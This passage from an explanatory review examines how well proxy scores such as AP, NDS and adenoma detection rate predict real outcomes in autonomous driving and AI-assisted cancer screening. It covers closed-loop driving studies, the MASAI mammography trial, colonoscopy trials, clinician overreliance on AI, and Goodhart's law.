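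A plausible explanation for that warning is that a plan that brakes three metres too early is as far from the correct plan as one that brakes three metres too late, but only the late one hits the car ahead. Still, the ranking of the scores is less certain than it looks in the table. The 16 detectors are eight pairs, so they aren't fully independent. Even if they were, the 95% interval for the correlation with the driving score would run from about 0.6 to 0.95 for NDS and from about 0.5 to 0.9 for both AP and average displacement.

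The half-trained detectors probably inflate the correlations, as the weak generators did for GenEval. The team also computed the detection scores from the same drives that produced the collisions. A public benchmark uses fixed recordings from elsewhere, so its scores may well predict driving performance less accurately.

Giving nearby objects more weight in AP raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favors cautious cars, which complete less of the route. The best detection score therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict safety or overall driving performance.

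### Closed-loop tests since 2025

Schreier's test was closed-loop, meaning the car's actions changed what it saw next. An open-loop test uses fixed recordings, so even if the car plans to brake late, the next frame it sees is still the one recorded on the original drive.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how well detection scores correlate with the collision rate in the team's earlier closed-loop simulation. The correlations were 0.699 for mAP and 0.806 for NDS, somewhat lower than Schreier's figures but in the same order. The team's own safety score, NDS-USC, reached 0.925. It averages NDS with a measure of whether each predicted box covers the object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these correlations, and an independent team would have more reason than the score's designers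 to look for cases where NDS-USC fails.

Training for safety can also lower NDS while the planned driving improves. Liao's team added a training term to SparseDrive, a network that learns detection and planning together, to stress the side of each object nearest the car. Averaged over ten training runs, NDS fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, but the collision rate of the plans fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. Choosing the version with the higher NDS would therefore have meant more collisions. The test was open-loop, on nuScenes recordings, so it is weaker evidence than a closed-loop drive. With two ordinary detectors, the same kind of training raised NDS as well, so the two goals do not always conflict.

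Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, tested systems that let cars share sensor data with other vehicles and roadside equipment. They ran four of these systems and a single-car detector in closed loop. AP was on average 15.4% lower on drives that ended in a violation, such as a collision or an unfinished route, than on drives without one. But a crowded junction makes both detection and driving harder, so the low AP may not have caused the violations.

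The link was weaker between systems. V2XViT had the best driving score but a lower AP than two of the others, both on drives with violations and on drives without. The differences in driving were small, though. The collision rates of 26.3%, 31.6% and 36.8% correspond to five, six and seven collisions in 19 drives. Guo's team also sorted the detection errors into six types. Under normal communication, only one type, failure to correct a badly placed box, significantly predicted violations (p = 0.047). Even if no type predicted violations, six independent tests would produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time.

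*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined cars that use one network for both detection and planning, and found that most collisions involved objects the planner had detected. Detected objects accounted for 71% to 85% of collisions and undetected ones for 10.6% to 20.7%, so finding every missed object would have addressed only about a tenth to a fifth of the collisions. An object counted as detected if the predicted centre was within two metres, so some of the predicted boxes may have been badly placed.

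*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes a similar gap in driving models that build on language models. In 24 simulated reconstructions of scenes, the researchers placed a stationary car in the path of one of these models and let the model replan as it approached. The rate of frontal collisions rose from about one in four to about four in five. The model hit something in 13 of the 18 scenes it had previously driven without a collision. If the model perceived the car, as the title suggests, improving its detection score would not have prevented these collisions.

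None of these studies repeats Schreier's experiment with a wide range of current detectors and planners, so nobody knows whether correlations of 0.8 or more still hold. Such correlations seem most likely to hold where a separate planner depends entirely on the detector's boxes, as in Schreier's car. They are a poor guide to networks that plan from their own internal features.

### Fitting the planner, the simulator or the score

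Closed-loop simulation measures the driving outcome directly, which no detection score does, but its result is specific to the planner and simulator used. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) gave two published planners the output of a low-compute detector and a full detector in 1,440 recorded traffic situations. The choice of detector affected the collision measure in 24 situations for PDM-Closed but in only one for IDM, so a study that used only IDM would have found that the detector hardly mattered. In a quarter of the 24 PDM-Closed situations, the full detector led to the worse result.

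How well a score predicts driving also depends on the simulator. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested how well scores computed from recordings predict a complete system's driving. One of them, the PDM score, predicted driving less well in CARLA than in nuPlan, a simpler simulator. The best score in the study had a correlation of 0.69 with CARLA's driving score.

Measures based on a planner's output can also mislead. A traditional one is the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took. In 2018, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* found that errors in predicting an expert's actions were only weakly related to driving quality. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between path distance and driving score in newer systems (ρ = −0.36, p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest distance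 of any method trained without copying a stronger model, but the second-worst driving score.

The PDM score, which checks a short simulation of the plan for collisions and progress, did better in the same study. Its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90 across eight methods. But selecting models by such a score can still mislead a team. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 checkpoints from each of two versions of one driving model. Better open-loop progress scores went with better closed-loop driving, but open-loop collision scores correlated negatively with it. The paper suggests this is probably because recorded traffic does not react to the car, whereas real drivers do. A team that kept the checkpoint with the best open-loop collision score would therefore tend to choose one that drives worse.

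Training can fit a model even more closely to a score. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trained one driving model in two ways. In open-loop tests, the version trained open-loop planned collision-free paths in 76.5% of cases, compared with 53.4% for the version trained closed-loop. This may be because the closed-loop simulation carries out only the first point of each planned path, so training in it does little to improve the later points, which the open-loop score also counts.

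A detector could exploit PKL in a similar way. Since the planner is a network, a developer could train a detector against it, as laboratories train image generators against reward models. If the planner treats a lorry and a wall alike, a detector could report a wall instead of the lorry with almost no effect on its score. It could also stop reporting people on the pavement if they don't affect the planner's output, although a robot taxi has to find its passengers there, as Philion and colleagues note. Neither they nor Schreier's team trained a detector on a planner-based score, so the extent to which detectors would exploit one in practice is unknown.

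Safety scores that don't use a planner also have loopholes. In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, an earlier paper on the idea behind NDS-USC, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) point out that a detector could satisfy their safety rule by placing every box just in front of the car, which would then never move. They therefore use the rule alongside accuracy scores and keep accuracy in the training objective.

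The natural safeguard is to test detectors with a planner and a second simulator that the developers haven't used for tuning. But simulation is slow. In Schreier's study, testing one detector in simulation took three days on a single graphics card, while computing its detection scores took about four minutes. Developers will keep using AP and NDS to discard weak detectors, and simulated drives are best reserved for the few that remain.

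## Clinical trials and routine use of detection systems

Finding out whether a medical detector helps patients takes several steps. Developers first measure its accuracy on stored scans with known diagnoses. A trial can then measure what clinicians find when they use it, and long follow-up can show whether fewer patients develop advanced cancer or die. Each result is a proxy for the next but does not guarantee it. A radiologist may dismiss a tumour that the detector marked correctly, or find one that grows so slowly it would never have done harm. The guides in *Metrics Reloaded* help developers choose a score for stored scans, but even a well-chosen score covers only the first step.

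### Why most alarms in screening are false

Sensitivity, which detection researchers call recall, is the share of people with a disease that a test flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people that it clears. Suppose a detector scores 90% on both. In a screening programme, perhaps 5 in 1,000 people have cancer. In a test set, half the cases may be cancers, so that researchers have enough to study.

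| | Screening | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| With cancer | 50 | 5,000 |
| With cancer and flagged | 45 | 4,500 |
| Healthy but flagged | 995 | 500 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 4.3% | 90% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, the medical name for precision. With prevalence π, it is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

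The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but so many of the people screened are healthy that false alarms far outnumber true ones. Specificity would have to be about 99.5% for half of the alarms to be true.

Average precision (AP) is calculated from precision, which falls as cancer becomes rarer, so an AP measured on a test set that is half cancers does not apply to a screening programme, where few people have cancer. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated without prevalence, but they can also differ between the test set and the clinic. If the cancers in the test set are larger or easier to see than those in the clinic, the detector will miss a larger share of cancers in the clinic than it did in the test.

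### Older computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and leaves the decision to the radiologist. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

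The early evidence came mainly from selected mammograms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had originally passed as negative, including 31 from women whose cancer appeared before their next screening. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings of the cancer cases, up from 32.2% without it. They wanted further tests in 23.9% of readings of the cancer-free cases, up from 16.9%. CAD had marked something on 82% of the cancer-free cases.

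In routine use, CAD still produced false alarms, and its benefit was hard to detect. A 2007 study led by Joshua Fenton covered 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed. According to the National Cancer Institute, Fenton's team estimated that for every additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, 156 women were called back unnecessarily and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy.

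*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) was a later, larger study, covering 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, the share of women called back rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at centres that introduced CAD, and sensitivity did not change.

Both studies included the early years of CAD, when radiologists were still learning to use it. Lehman and colleagues therefore examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009:

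| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity of 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. The last row suggests that CAD may have caused radiologists to miss cancers, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this finding comes from a subgroup. CAD use was also not randomized, so radiologists may have used it more often on difficult mammograms.

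Base rates help explain why the laboratory results did not carry over to clinical practice. In the most optimistic case Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD leads to one additional cancer diagnosis per 1,000 women. To benefit from that one correct mark, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. Finding known cancers on selected mammograms was a poor proxy for helping radiologists pick out the rare correct mark.

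CAD did better as a substitute for a second radiologist. In England, two people normally read each mammogram. The randomised trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* compared this with one reader using CAD, and most of its 31,057 participants had their mammograms read both ways. One reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers without it found 199. The reader with CAD called back slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%.

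### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a newer system, Transpara, in southwest Sweden. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI support, the reading worked like this:

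1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious places. The radiologists first read the images without these marks, then switched them on.
4. The radiologists decided whom to call back. They were free to overrule the system, and they called back only 38.9% of the women in its highest-risk group, roughly the top 1%.

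The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, that screening did not detect. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published this result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table combines both papers:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
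| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Share of call-backs that were cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a randomized trial, radiologists using the detection system found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This is strong evidence that the system affects what clinicians find, because random assignment rules out most of the alternative explanations that weaken the American studies.

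The evidence on interval cancers is less certain. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the team had set out to do, but the confidence interval also includes no change. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* therefore overstates the result by reporting that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The AI group had fewer interval cancers larger than 2 centimetres (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present this only as a descriptive finding.

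The two rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the remaining 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those, which is called overdiagnosis, exposes women to treatment they do not need. Chance may also account for part of the difference.

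Sensitivity cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. With AI, it was 338/420, or 80.5%. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. Most of the rise from 73.8% therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not those cancers would have done harm.

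Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, having grown into the surrounding tissue, and most of the increase was in small cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. There was no increase in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that often stays harmless. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, with 100 cases against 67. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, suggests that this pattern reflects a real benefit and not overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. If AI mainly brings diagnoses forward, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

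MASAI tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine, in a country where radiologists call back few women. They called back 1.9% of the group screened without AI, compared with about 9% in Lehman's American data. Most of the radiologists were also experienced. A hospital with different machines, patients or habits would need to check its own results.

### Colonoscopy and small polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can develop into cancer over many years. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems highlight possible polyps on the video as the doctor works.

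*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes two randomised trials. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, AI raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

Most of the gain in Repici's trial came from small adenomas:

| Size of adenoma | With AI | Without AI |
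|---|---|---|
| 5 mm or less | 33.7% of patients | 26.5% |
| 6 to 9 mm | 10.6% | 5.8% |
| Any size | 54.8% | 40.4% |

If each patient appears in only one size group, the two groups under 10 mm account for 12.0 points of the 14.4-percentage-point increase. That would leave a rise from 8.1% to 10.5% for adenomas of 10 mm or more, which is about as large as its standard error. The trial therefore gives little evidence about these large adenomas, which doctors class as advanced because they are more likely to become cancer.

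ADR counts a patient with one 3 mm adenoma the same as a patient with several large ones. It is still a reasonable proxy, since removing adenomas can prevent cancer and a doctor who overlooks many small ones may overlook large ones too. But a system that mostly detects additional tiny adenomas could raise ADR a lot while preventing few cancers.

Neither trial measured cancers or deaths, and both were too small to do so usefully. If AI cut the number of patients who developed bowel cancer during follow-up from 5 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, a trial with 500 patients per group would have, on average, 2.5 cancers without AI and 2 with it. A trial would need about 70,000 patients per group, followed for years, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

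Guideline panels had to decide without such a trial. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against AI assistance, and an international panel writing in The BMJ made a weak recommendation against routine use. AI assistance finds more adenomas and may prevent some cancers, but the expected reduction in cancer is small and uncertain. Patients found to have more adenomas also return for more follow-up colonoscopies, which cost money and carry some risk.

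### When clinicians rely on the system

A detector can also change how clinicians judge images. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would, and the ratings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that radiologists can follow bad advice, but not how often they do so at work.

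Readers can also overlook a cancer because the detection system did not mark it. In an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, median sensitivity on the cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it fits Lehman's finding that radiologists may have missed more cancers with CAD. A detector's standalone accuracy does not measure this effect. Two detectors with the same sensitivity may affect readers differently if one misses cancers that radiologists would otherwise catch and the other misses cancers that they would miss anyway.

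Relying on AI may also affect how doctors perform without it. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors' adenoma detection rate in these colonoscopies was 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the team adjusted for other recorded differences.

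Doctors may have come to depend on the highlighted boxes and searched less carefully without them. But this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may have been different in the later period, and the season or workload may have affected the result. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of such a loss and treats the result as an early signal.

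If the loss is real, future trials would also overstate what AI adds to ordinary practice, because doctors who have grown used to AI would do worse in the comparison group than they once did.

### Goodhart's law and other causes

Most of these failures have causes other than Goodhart's law. The low share of true alarms in screening results from a change of population and would occur even if nobody had tuned the detector. Populations can also differ in less obvious ways. Transpara's developers calibrated it to give about a tenth of examinations the top score, but only 7.2% of those in MASAI received it. Dependence on AI suggestions is a change in clinicians' behaviour, and better training or a different display might reduce it. A trial that is too small or too short to measure cancer deaths leaves the link between proxy and target unknown, but does not show that the link has broken.

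*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one commercial system on Norwegian screening data, and its results are the closest thing here to evidence of Goodhart's law. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0%.

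Results on screen-detected cancers alone would have shown a clear improvement, but the update brought no overall gain on cancers that radiologists would otherwise miss, where a system helps most. Goodhart's law could explain this if the developers trained or selected the new version mainly on cancers that radiologists had already found. Another explanation could be that the images limit detection, because some interval cancers are not yet visible at screening. Comparing the two versions only on interval cancers that experts can see in the earlier mammogram would help distinguish these explanations.

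Doctors' incentives can distort the ADR in a similar way. If a hospital rewards doctors for a high ADR, they may search more carefully, but they could also concentrate on tiny polyps, or search less carefully after finding one adenoma because further ones do not count. The colonoscopy trials do not show whether this happens. Recording the number and size of adenomas alongside the ADR would make it easier to notice, and following patients for later cancers would show whether it matters.
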